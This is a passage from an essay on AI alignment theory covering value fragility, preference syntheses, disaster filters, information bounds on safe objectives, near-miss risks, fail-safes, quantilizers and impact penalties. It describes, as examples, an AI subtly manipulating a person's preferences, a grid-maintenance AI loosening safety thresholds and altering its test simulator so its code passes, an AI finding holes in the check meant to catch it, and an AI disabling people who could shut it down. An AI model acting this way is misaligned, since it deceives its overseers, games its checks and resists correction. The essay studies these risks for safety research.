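If there were moral truths, an AI that began with slightly wrong values might discover those truths as it grew more capable, as it would discover a mistake in its physics. People could then tolerate errors at the start. Constructivists, or at least the Humean ones, seem to have given up this way of correcting them.

Yudkowsky has long denied that reflection would correct an agent's mistaken goals. Carlsmith quotes his explanation in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. When an agent has a false belief, its predictions fail and reality "hits back". Nothing similar happens to an agent whose goals match human wishes in familiar cases but differ elsewhere. Many different goals remain stable after any amount of reflection, so thinking harder doesn't correct them.

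But moral truth would provide less protection than it first appears to. Rationalists such as Leibniz thought that reason can perceive moral truths that exist independently. Kant objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such truths guide only someone who already wants to be guided by them. An AI could therefore learn the whole moral truth, report it accurately when asked, and go on making paperclips. So the constructivist gives up only a protection that would have worked on an AI that already wanted to do what is right.

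Korsgaard's theory is supposed to close this gap. She argues that when people deliberate, they confer value on their goals and so treat themselves as a source of value. To be coherent, they must then value humanity in themselves and in everyone else. If this applied to every rational agent, a reflective AI could not coherently disregard people. Critics answer that what makes a thing valuable needn't be valuable itself. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but illness isn't valuable. Even if Korsgaard is right, a Mafioso who fails as a rational agent can still collect protection money, and a powerful AI could presumably keep pursuing its goals despite the same failure.

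Realism and constructivism therefore leave nearly the same room for error. Both need an AI that already cares about getting people's values right. Given such an AI, the realist can hope that it will correct the developers' mistakes. The Humean constructivist can hope for this only where Ana's other preferences reveal a mistake.

Steiner considers an AI that imitates human reasoning, only faster and better. He thinks it would cover the range of human values and avoid extremes fairly well. But people have to decide what counts as "better" reasoning, and they can do so only by their preferences about how to reason.

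### When the standard moves

Ana's preferences change, and an AI that runs her household will be one of the causes. This creates a problem for Armstrong's test. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that she gives equal weight to having her choices respected and being happy, so her q is 0.5, while the AI acts on a q of 0.2. As she gets used to the AI's decisions, as people do, her q moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's each year.

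| Years | Ana's q | The AI's q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

If Ana tolerates a gap of up to 0.1, the AI fails her test for the first ten years and passes from the eleventh, although it hasn't changed. Someone who believes the true q is 0.5 could still call this a lasting error. A constructivist who judges the AI by Ana's current preferences would have to say the error has shrunk almost to nothing.

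Armstrong suggested doing something like this deliberately. In his agenda he wrote that if people were confident that a synthesis was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate a person's preferences towards it. When asked why, he said that someone who hears a machine announce their true preferences is likely to rebel and insist on slightly different ones. A reader proposed letting people rebel and changing the synthesis to match, arguing that anyone who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the AI less. The manipulation would also destroy evidence, because Ana's objection to a synthesis is one of the few signs that it is wrong about her preferences.

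Armstrong's definition could keep the gap from growing, because his utility function represents a person at a given time or over a short interval. Developers could judge the AI by Ana's preferences on the day it started work, and the gap would stay at 0.30. But that would also treat everything she later learned as a departure from the standard. If she came to value her independence more after a year of nursing, for reasons she thought were good, an AI held to her original preferences would count this as drift. A fixed standard protects her from the AI, but she needs one that can change to protect her freedom to change her mind. Telling the AI to respect only the changes she makes freely would do both, but no one can say which changes those are.

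A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a post about Armstrong's approach, thought that people must eventually hand control to a reflection procedure or a framework that somebody specified in advance. The commenter thought Armstrong's rejection of objective values might not be far from a suitable framework, but saw many open questions about how to combine basic preferences. A reader of the agenda itself asked how anyone could be confident that even an ideal version of the procedure captures what people care about. Armstrong answered that much of the agenda is an argument that it does, and that the question needs more research.

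The strongest reason to think that constructed values leave less room for error is that early choices, such as how much to trust what people say when they are tired, shape the preferences people later use to judge those choices. Without true values to measure it against, an early mistake could become the standard instead of remaining a mistake.

### Are other people paperclip maximisers?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the fragility thesis to people. He asks how similar people's values are, since the differences between two people might be enough to ruin a future that one of them optimised. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience. If they still accepted it on reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

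Groups that agree about nearly everything can also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They think in similar ways, but given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith suspects that the classical utilitarians could split again over which precise pattern of experience is the best pleasure, and that each faction would regard the others' universes as nearly worthless. He also points out that many people care mostly about themselves, their families and their communities. Two complete egoists, for example, have the same kind of values but want incompatible things.

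Followed to its end, the reasoning implies that no one can trust anyone else's values. Even a person's own future self would be untrustworthy, because reading a book or falling in love changes someone's values a little. Carlsmith describes where these premises lead but doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given the power to shape the future, would produce something far better than paperclips. But he thinks anyone who rejects the conclusion has to weaken one of the premises or add a fact about human beings that blocks it.

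The usual candidate is *convergence on reflection*, the hypothesis that most people's values on reflection would be similar. Carlsmith calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People do share bodies, genes and ways of thinking that AI systems lack. But nobody has shown that these similarities are large enough to defeat the extremal Goodhart argument, which applies however small the differences are. Carlsmith's more hopeful guess is about variations on a single person, which differ much less.

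Nate Soares has predicted that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, whose behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this also fairly describes human minds, so if it is a reason to expect AI systems to reach strange goals through reflection, it is some reason to expect the same of people. The usual arguments against expecting this of people may also apply to AI systems. For example, someone might hope that people's selfish wishes will eventually be satisfied, so that their more generous ones determine what happens to the rest of the universe. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI wishes that can be satisfied in the same way.

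This applies to syntheses too. Two syntheses of Ana's preferences are like two people who grew up in the same house and disagree about a few things. Someone who thinks small differences are ruinous can't also hold that any faithful synthesis will do, unless they judge each synthesis only by its own scores. Armstrong has to argue that syntheses of one person differ in ways that matter less. This is plausible for differences in weights, at least with diminishing returns, as the square-root model suggested. It is much less plausible for extensions to new situations, because the company synthesis and the no-pretence synthesis could fill a galaxy with very different things.

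If every synthesis of Ana's values led to the same values on reflection, it wouldn't matter which one the developers built. But Armstrong distrusts methods that converge easily, so he has to accept several answers, and he needs each to be tolerable by the standards of the others.

Human beings are the closest thing we have to a test of whether small differences in values are ruinous. Carlsmith suggests that if slightly different human values turned out not to ruin one another's futures, this would be a clue about how much to fear slightly different AI values. People with different values mostly live together without ruin, but the laws and rivals that Grace and her critics pointed to limit everyone's power, partly by design, so we don't know what people would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith writes that, seen this way, the alignment problem looks less like a story about values and more like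 one about the balance of power.

A commenter on the essay used population growth to test the idea that powerful strangers are bad for us. Each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet hardly anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter expected the same to hold if 72 billion AI systems of about human ability joined today's population, provided they weren't warlike, took part in human culture and didn't unite against people.

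A balance of power might do for Ana what no rule about syntheses could. If the three syntheses guided three separate AI systems, each able to block the others, the no-pretence system would veto the replica and they would probably settle on the recordings and the dinners. This works only if each system has enough power to enforce its veto. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to make such deals with one another and leave out humans, who would have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith is sympathetic to that worry and thinks goodness needs some real power of its own, though not a dictator's.

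## Is "avoid disaster" easier to specify than "get values right"?

The three syntheses of Ana's values differ on a replica of her father, but presumably all three rule out the bliss drug. If every reasonable account of what people want rules out the same terrible outcomes, developers could tell an AI to avoid those outcomes and leave the disputed questions open, including exactly how much weight to give happiness.

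### Stronger aversions, wider margins

Armstrong gave Wei Dai one reason to hope that "avoid disaster" is easier to specify: people's preferences seem stronger on the negative side. Similarly, in *very different very adequate outcomes*, he rules out q = 0 without saying which intermediate value of q is best.

Strong aversions would give an AI more room for error. When happiness is capped at 10, Ana's AI gives her the drug if q is below 0.3 and hires the weekend nurse if q is between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose that 5 is neutral on each scale and that each point below 5 counts three times as much as a point above it. The drug's 0 for respected choices becomes −10, the nursing home's 2 becomes −4, and the 4 that Ana's own plan scores for happiness becomes 2. The AI now hires the nurse for every q from about 0.15 to 0.71, nearly twice the old range, because each of the other options contains something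 Ana would hate. But the neutral point and the factor of three are two more free choices, and Armstrong's remark is only an impression of how losses feel.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes two conceptions of alignment. On the *minimalist* one, developers tie an AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. On the *maximalist* one, they align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gabriel agrees with minimalists that optimising exclusively for almost any metric could turn out badly, but doubts that minimalism is ultimately enough, because a system could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what is best. This objection leaves open whether the minimalist aim is achievable. Gabriel also thinks the central task is to find principles that people with very different moral beliefs can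 endorse on reflection, and a short list of disasters to avoid looks like a good place to start.

Carlsmith's exception for people who mainly want to prevent suffering is a more structural reason. The exception holds as long as most directions in which the universe could be steered don't involve suffering.

Few ways of arranging a galaxy contain suffering, but few contain living people either, so an AI that missed its target at random would probably prevent suffering by leaving nobody alive. An AI can obey "avoid extinction" only by maintaining something as specific as a habitable planet, even though the instruction sounds like a prohibition.

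### Four disasters, from clear to disputed

Extinction is the easiest disaster to specify. Almost everyone would call it a disaster, apart from some people who care only about suffering, and an AI could check whether people are alive. But the developers still have to decide who counts as a person. If replicas like the one of Ana's father count, the AI could let all biological humans die out. If only biological humans count, keeping a few hundred of them alive in a bunker would be enough. An AI that only minimised the chance of extinction might even prefer the bunker, since travel and research carry risks.

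Most people would also call the permanent loss of human control a disaster, but it is harder to say when it has happened. Ana gladly lets the AI pay her bills, and nobody controls the world economy today. The test seems to be whether people could take control back if they wanted to. An AI could pass that test by making sure nobody ever wants to, which is uncomfortably close to Armstrong's suggestion that an AI might nudge people's preferences towards a synthesis. People also disagree about whether the loss is always bad. Carlsmith notes that, on some conceptions of alignment, it seems we should expect a benign AI takeover even if developers get a superintelligence's values exactly right.

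Moral theories disagree about a future in which people are contented but have no freedom. Armstrong thinks it is plainly a disaster, while someone who counts only happiness might think it is close to the best possible future. To recognise it as a disaster, an AI needs some view about how happiness compares with having a say. This is the question about q again, but the AI needs only a rough answer, that q isn't close to 0.

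The last case is a future worth 5% of the best one. By Dai's conversion, it is as bad as a 95% risk of extinction and a 5% chance of the best future, though the people living in it might call it paradise. To recognise it as a disaster, an AI would have to know how good the best future is. If "disaster" includes this case, "avoid disaster" is no easier to specify than "get values right", and most people might not want the AI to enforce it. Bostrom's maxipok rule aims only to avoid existential catastrophe, so how hard it is to follow depends on how many of the cases in this list count as catastrophes.

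Each step also rules out outcomes that the previous one allowed. The bunker passes the test for extinction but fails the test for control, and a population on the bliss drug might pass the test for control by voting to keep the AI in charge. The tests that people agree on most also allow the widest range of outcomes.

### A filter with ten holes

Suppose the developers settle on a list anyway and build a filter that checks each of the AI's options against it. Of a million options, 10,000 are disasters. The filter passes every safe option and mistakenly passes 10 disasters, so it catches 99.9% of the disasters. An AI that chooses at random among the remaining 990,010 options picks a disaster about once in 99,000 tries, but an optimiser that prefers those 10 options to the rest picks one every time.

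The optimiser's preference for the ten is an assumption. If its scores had nothing to do with which disasters slip through, its favourite option would also be a disaster only once in 99,000 times. But the same feature can easily both fool the filter and raise the score. A filter that checks whether Ana is smiling and says she is fine would let the drug through, and an AI that judges her happiness from the same signs would rate the drug above everything else.

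The danger also depends on how many options the AI compares. In this table, the AI compares a random selection of the options that pass and always prefers a disaster if it finds one.

| Options compared | Chance of disaster, 10 slip through | Chance of disaster, 1 slips through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 66% | 10% |
| All that pass | 100% | 100% |

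A filter that lets through one disaster instead of ten makes a limited search about ten times safer, but the improvement makes no difference for an AI that can search everything.

The best argument for filters is that wrongly rejecting a safe option loses people only a little value, while wrongly passing a disaster can ruin them. So developers can make the filter much stricter than necessary. If it rejects every disaster and a random half of the safe options, the AI still has 495,000 safe options, and the best of them is probably nearly as good as the best of all. Developers don't need to know exactly where the line between acceptable and disastrous runs, as long as the filter errs on the cautious side of it everywhere.

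It is difficult to make a filter work everywhere. The spikes that Cross and colleagues constructed are disasters too thin for tests to find, and a strict filter that misses one still lets a disaster through. Gabriel sees a related problem with rights, which some philosophers treat as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He thinks it may be hard to guarantee that an agent trained mainly to optimise will respect them. The most promising method he knows of adds constraints to the optimisation, but developers must specify the constraints fully in advance, and the agent tends to respect them only approximately.

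### How many bits does safety take?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to work out how much a designer would have to tell an AI to keep it safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes, rather than ones that score the AI's actions directly, such as a reward for imitating what a human would do.

One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how few outages there are and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts itself down, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Both tricks make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could forbid each trick after noticing it, but there may be too many to list beforehand.

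Marklund et al. define catastrophe using two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result from an AI whose behaviour reflects no information about the world or about people's preferences. For example, a robot with a randomly initialised neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected result from an extremely capable AI that pursues a goal unrelated to people's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot whose goal was to make its camera images match some arbitrary pattern might rearrange the world to do so. The contemporary value is normally much higher, and performance below a threshold somewhere between the two counts as catastrophic.

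Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the AI's objective must contain about people's preferences if the AI is to stay above the threshold. A simple version shows why the minimum can be so large:

1. Every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. One outcome in 100 is safe.
2. Chance divides the outcomes among 1,000 menus. Only one menu will be available, and the designer doesn't know which when writing the objective.
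3. The AI finds out which menu is available and picks the outcome on it that the objective rates highest.
4. If the designer writes the objective blindly, the AI picks a safe outcome 1% of the time.
5. To raise this to 90%, the objective must point to a safe outcome on most of the menus. That takes at least about 5.5 bits per menu on average, or about 5,500 bits in all.

In the same world, an AI that acts at random could be safe 95% of the time, if most random actions lead to ordinary results. So the incompetent AI is fine, and the competent AI needs a long message from its designer. The general theorem says

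I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the information in the objective, V† is the threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the value that comes from pursuing an unrelated goal. The number p is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, given how uncertain the designer is about the world, so 1/p plays the part of the number of menus. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

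D(a ‖ b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The formula lets us compare a demanding standard with a modest one. Suppose V̄ + σ̄/2 is one millionth and p is one billionth.

| Average value required (best possible = 1) | Bits per menu | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.5 | 2.2 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 190 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 15 megabytes |

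The lowest standard needs about 150 times less information than the highest, so on this measure avoiding disaster is easier than getting values right. But every row is proportional to the number of menus. If p were a thousand times smaller, the lowest standard would need more information than the highest needs now. The figures are also minimums, and the true requirements may be much larger.

How much information a real system would need is mostly guesswork. Marklund et al. suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be hopeless. But the terabytes are for describing one possible future in full. A designer who only needs to specify some safe future could leave out every detail that doesn't affect safety, which is probably most of them. A specification of a few gigabytes wouldn't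 be prohibitive, since language models train on far more text than that, and some of it describes what people want.

The theorem also needs strong conditions. The values of different outcomes must be independent, so an AI that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether the next one is. The outcomes the AI can bring about must be unrelated to what people value. The designer must fix the objective before the AI learns about the world, and the AI must then maximise it with full knowledge of how the world works. Real AI systems often run with their parameters frozen after training, and the paper leaves open whether such systems behave as if they maximise anything.

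In a second theorem, Marklund and his co-authors relax the first condition by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance that the AI can reach a group. They argue that this need not help, because if similar outcomes are available in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But suppose each outcome is available one time in 1,000, independently of the others, and a group contains 10,000 outcomes. The AI can then reach the group 99.995% of the time, and the 1,000 menus shrink to about one. Whether a designer needs thousands of bits or a handful depends on which case is closer to the truth. Ana's household is some evidence for the second, since another nurse is usually available when one is busy.

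*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. The AI starts from the best uninformed policy and is penalized more the further it moves away. However few bits the designer can provide, some objective and penalty strength will make the AI do better than the contemporary value, provided only that some uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. An AI of suitably limited power can therefore be both safe and useful without a full account of what people value. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is, and it could be tiny. It also doesn't provide a way to find the right amount of power, and as in the railway example with one misrated crash, a system can improve steadily until shortly before it collapses.

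### Disaster compared with what?

The definition of catastrophe in that work depends on what a very capable AI with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) dropped that definition for this reason and tried to find a better one.

Researchers usually compare an AI's results with the best possible result, but falling short of the best may do no harm. Some compare them with the worst possible result, which a capable and malicious AI would achieve. That comparison also misses the usual worry, which is that an AI will cause harm without intending to. Loggers who clear a rainforest harm its animals unintentionally, yet the animals still fare better than if the loggers had set out to torture them.

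Their replacement uses two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the AI and people carry on as they are. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences and takes the shortest possible computer program to describe. An AI's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η·(orthogonal value) + (1 − η)·(baseline value)

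At η = 0, the outcome is only as good as it would have been without the AI. At η = 1, the AI has undone everything that makes the present better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter. A robot that knocks over a vase has an η barely above 0. Cross and colleagues instead call a proxy "η-catastrophic" if it drives value down to a fixed level η.

Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, shows what an arbitrary arrangement would look like. Suppose the world has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block, and a player has spent years building a city. A program of 12 symbols can fill the world with random blocks, and another very short one can leave it empty. Either would destroy the city, and Marklund and colleagues think it very likely that no program that short could describe anything the player would want to keep. A program that short also couldn't describe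 what the player would hate most. For a player with a phobia of spiders, that might be a city of giant spider buildings, which random blocks almost never form.

The paper calculates both values exactly in a smaller world, a grid with one square that people like best and another that they like least. People start near the best square and drift towards it. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from where people already are and 3.7 from their future progress. An AI that permanently froze this world in its present state would score 4.1, which makes it 0.47-catastrophic. The definition therefore counts permanent stagnation as nearly half as bad as losing everything, without listing stagnation as a separate kind of disaster.

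By this definition, the 5% future is not a disaster if it is better than what people would have achieved without the AI. This agrees with common sense but conflicts with Moorhouse and MacAskill. The definition may also be the right standard for deciding whether to switch a system on, since the alternative is to leave it off.

The definition is a tool for researchers who analyse risk, not a rule for an AI to follow. Both reference points use people's true preferences, so an AI could apply the definition only if it already knew them. The definition also makes sense only if the baseline is better than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues can imagine exceptions but call them contrived. Someone who thinks the misery of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world today would disagree, because they would consider an empty planet better than the baseline.

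### When almost right is worse than unrelated

The standard example of a bad outcome has been an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people. Brian Tomasik thinks that an AI with almost the right goals might be worse, and on his website, Reducing Suffering, he calls this a *near miss*. A paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to create minds, but an AI that cares about something close to human happiness will create a great many, and they may suffer if it makes them wrongly.

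His simplest example is an otherwise perfect copy of humanity's utility function with its sign flipped. The more precisely the developers had described human values, the worse the result would be. Independent teams could check one another's signs, but small slips like this do happen. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff, asked about a hacker's email, replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", which did harm that a gibberish reply would not have done.

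In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than in the first example, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

Near misses complicate Carlsmith's remark that values focused on preventing bad things are less fragile. Such values are robust to errors that leave the AI pursuing something unrelated, but not to errors that make it pursue what it was meant to prevent. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cares about reducing suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but if a sign error made it maximize suffering instead, it would cause nearly all of the rest. If the chance of such an error is more than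 one in a million, adding the concern does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't claim to know the overall answer. But the same problem applies to any detailed list of disasters to avoid, because a sign error would make the AI pursue the outcomes people dread most.

The argument implies that more research could either raise or lower the risk of a near miss. The risk is close to zero if nobody does alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero if the research succeeds completely, so it peaks somewhere in between.

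Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. A near-miss AI that creates unhappy minds might still understand enough to spare them the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in pain if that helped it make paperclips. A near miss might also distort the AI's idea of a mind so badly that it creates few real ones. The case for worrying most about near misses depends on flipped signs and any realistic errors that resemble them, and nobody knows how likely those are.

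### Planning for failure

Gloor (2016) argues in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that to reach a utopia, the right people have to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory account of what those values are, and perhaps also solve some hard problems about how it should make decisions. He argues that avoiding some of the possible outcomes should be easier than reaching one very specific outcome, so he proposes *fail-safe* measures, meant to make things less bad if control fails.

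One is a backup goal, which the AI switches to if its main goals don't meet certain safety criteria. The backup is simpler, less ambitious and less likely to turn out badly. Ana's AI might fall back to paying the bills and calling her sister. For developers who take no precautions, Gloor suggests *dummy goals* to use while they test new systems. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress with, and it should lead to a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly becomes very powerful.

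He also wants researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that partial progress doesn't leave the world worse off than no progress would. That means asking how each approach to alignment would fail, for example whether a failed hand-written goal would lead to a worse outcome than a failed procedure for working out people's values.

Gloor admits two difficulties with backup goals. People with different values have to agree on the safety criteria, and the backup has to take over in the right circumstances. The first difficulty already arose with the list of four disasters, where people soon disagreed. The second resembles the problem with the filter, because the check that decides whether the main goals have failed can also have holes. A capable AI that wants to keep its main goals has a strong incentive to find them.

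False alarms also matter. Suppose the main goals have a 10% chance of being disastrous and otherwise lead to the best future, worth 1. The check catches nine failures out of ten but also rejects 5% of sound systems, and the backup leads to a modest future worth 0.05. The chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1%. If the disaster is extinction, worth 0, the backup still lowers the expected value from 0.90 to 0.86, because false alarms too often replace the best future with a modest one. If the disaster is as bad as the best future is good, the backup raises the expected value from 0.80 to 0.85. So a fail-safe appeals most to people who fear something worse than extinction, or who care more about reaching a minimum standard than about how much of the best future's value is achieved.

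A modest goal is not necessarily a safe one. Gloor notes that an AI might create suffering as a by-product, through worker programs that can feel pain, simulations of evolution that contain conscious animals, or wars with other powerful AI systems. Carlsmith's suffering-focused ethicist is fairly relaxed about a universe of paperclips, but still has to worry about how the paperclips get made. A paperclip maximiser has reason to limit such projects, because they use resources that could go into paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no such reason, and could use whole galaxies for research and defence. Gloor concludes that if an AI escapes control, the maximiser may be less bad than the protector, although the protector might be easier to bargain with.

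## Can restraint and later correction make up for inaccurate values?

The fragility thesis describes an AI that optimises a fixed specification as hard as it can. Developers could instead build an AI that stops well short of the maximum, or one that lets people change its goals after they find a mistake. If either approach works, people could live with an AI whose values are somewhat wrong.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

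The obvious way to restrain an AI, telling it to stop at a result that is good enough, can fail because a minimum score excludes poor plans but not extreme ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips and accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and that plan passes.

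Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 to exclude the extreme plans as well. It needs a *base distribution*, which gives every action a probability and describes ordinary behaviour, for example how likely a person would be to take each action. A quantilizer with setting q then works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by how well they score on its utility function.
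2. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until they make up a share q of the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, with the same relative odds they had in the base distribution.

Suppose Ana's household AI considers a million weekly plans that a careful human carer might draw up, all equally likely. One of them puts Ana on the bliss drug, and the AI wrongly rates that plan highest. A maximiser would choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random among the 10,000 highest-rated plans, so it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the drug.

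The same limit applies to any kind of harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.

1. Step 3 raises the probability of each surviving action by a factor of 1/q at most, and every other action drops to 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

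So the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The derivation doesn't depend on the AI's values, so the bound holds however wrong they are. Accurate values make a quantilizer useful, but its safety comes from the base distribution. Even if a programmer flipped the sign of the utility function, the AI would choose among the worst 1% of the carer's plans rather than the worst possible plans.

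The table shows the trade-off for different settings of q, assuming that the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million.

| q | Average score of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary behaviour) | 5.0 | one in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | one in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | one in 10,000 |
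| 0.001 | 9.995 | one in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | certain |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first step, while every step multiplies the possible risk.

Developers already use a penalty on KL divergence to keep language models close to a base model, as *explained simply quantilizers* points out. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for someone who trusts ordinary behaviour and knows nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative. If a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as common as usual, all the harm might come from that action. No other strategy within this limit scores higher than quantilizing.

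The KL penalty doesn't impose such a limit. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa et al.'s setting, responses that the base model gave one time in a million could reach 1% of the total at a penalty of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, or keeping the best of 100 answers, could raise them to at most 0.01%.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor and her co-authors regard the base distribution as the main problem. It has to be safe to sample from, and a random choice from its top 1% must be likely to do the job. Ana's weekly plans meet both conditions because carers often plan good weeks. If she asked instead for a cure for her father's illness, and only one ordinary plan in a billion would find one, the AI would need a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of success. Disasters that occur in one plan in a million could then fill its whole shortlist. So a quantilizer is useful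 for tasks in which success is much more common than disaster when people try them. For similar reasons, *When to use quantilization* limits the method to tasks where it is enough to outperform a human demonstrator by a small factor.

The bound also weakens when an AI makes many choices in a row. Suppose a dangerous plan has six steps, and a carer would take each one independently one time in ten, completing all six about one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 might take all six with certainty, since each step is in the top tenth. If it chooses a whole plan at once, the chance is at most one in 100,000, but then someone has to supply a trustworthy distribution over whole plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Small risks also add up across users. If each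 of a million households has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, about 100 disasters would be expected.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when the AI's measure misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose one ordinary plan in a hundred catches a serious illness early, which gains 100 points, and one in a hundred leads to a fall, which loses 100 points, but the AI counts neither. In ordinary behaviour the two cancel out. But if the tenth of plans the AI ranks highest contains all the plans with falls and none that catch illnesses, one pick in ten causes a fall, and the average hidden loss is 10 points. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or plain maximisation gives a better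 guarantee than quantilizing.

The developers also have to choose q, and the right choice depends on k, the average hidden harm that ordinary behaviour does. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, the guaranteed result is 10 − 5q − k/q, which is highest at q = √(k/5). If k is 0.05, the best q is 0.1, which guarantees 9 points. If the developers think k is a hundred times smaller, they will choose q = 0.01, and the real guarantee falls to 4.95, the same as for copying ordinary behaviour. They might not notice, because the AI's visible performance would improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve results as someone turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning.

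A restrained AI might also build an unrestrained one. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or designs a successor. MIRI had given a partial answer. If ordinary people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, that action is rare in the base distribution, and the quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as common. The same reasoning applies when an AI with a modest goal could protect itself from interference by disabling the people who might shut it down. The argument works well for a distribution based on carers, but less well for one based on software engineers, whose work includes writing optimisers.

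Carey tested quantilizers on three small simulated tasks, each with a proxy that invited cheating:

- A car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finishing line, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the optimiser parked on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the optimiser leaned until it fell over.
- A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its proxy counted the trapped ball's points too.

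People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the ones with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers beat the optimiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Only the pinball task met the conditions for a guarantee. The experiments show that restraint can prevent crude cheating, but they provide little evidence that it produces better results than copying people.

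### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers also tried to restrain AI systems by penalising them for changing the world too much. In an early scheme by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, the AI predicts a summary of the world's state if it acts and if it does nothing, and is penalised according to how much the two predictions differ. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the flaw with the example of an AI that builds someone a house. The owner's life there would count as an impact, so the AI could lower its penalty by keeping the owner out.

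Alex Turner and others later moved away from summaries of the world and instead penalised an AI for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. They tested this in small simulated worlds. Armstrong still thought low impact wouldn't work unless the AI learned some, though not all, human values, and Turner disagreed. If Armstrong is right, an impact penalty reduces how much of human values developers need to specify, but doesn't remove the need.

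### An AI that asks first

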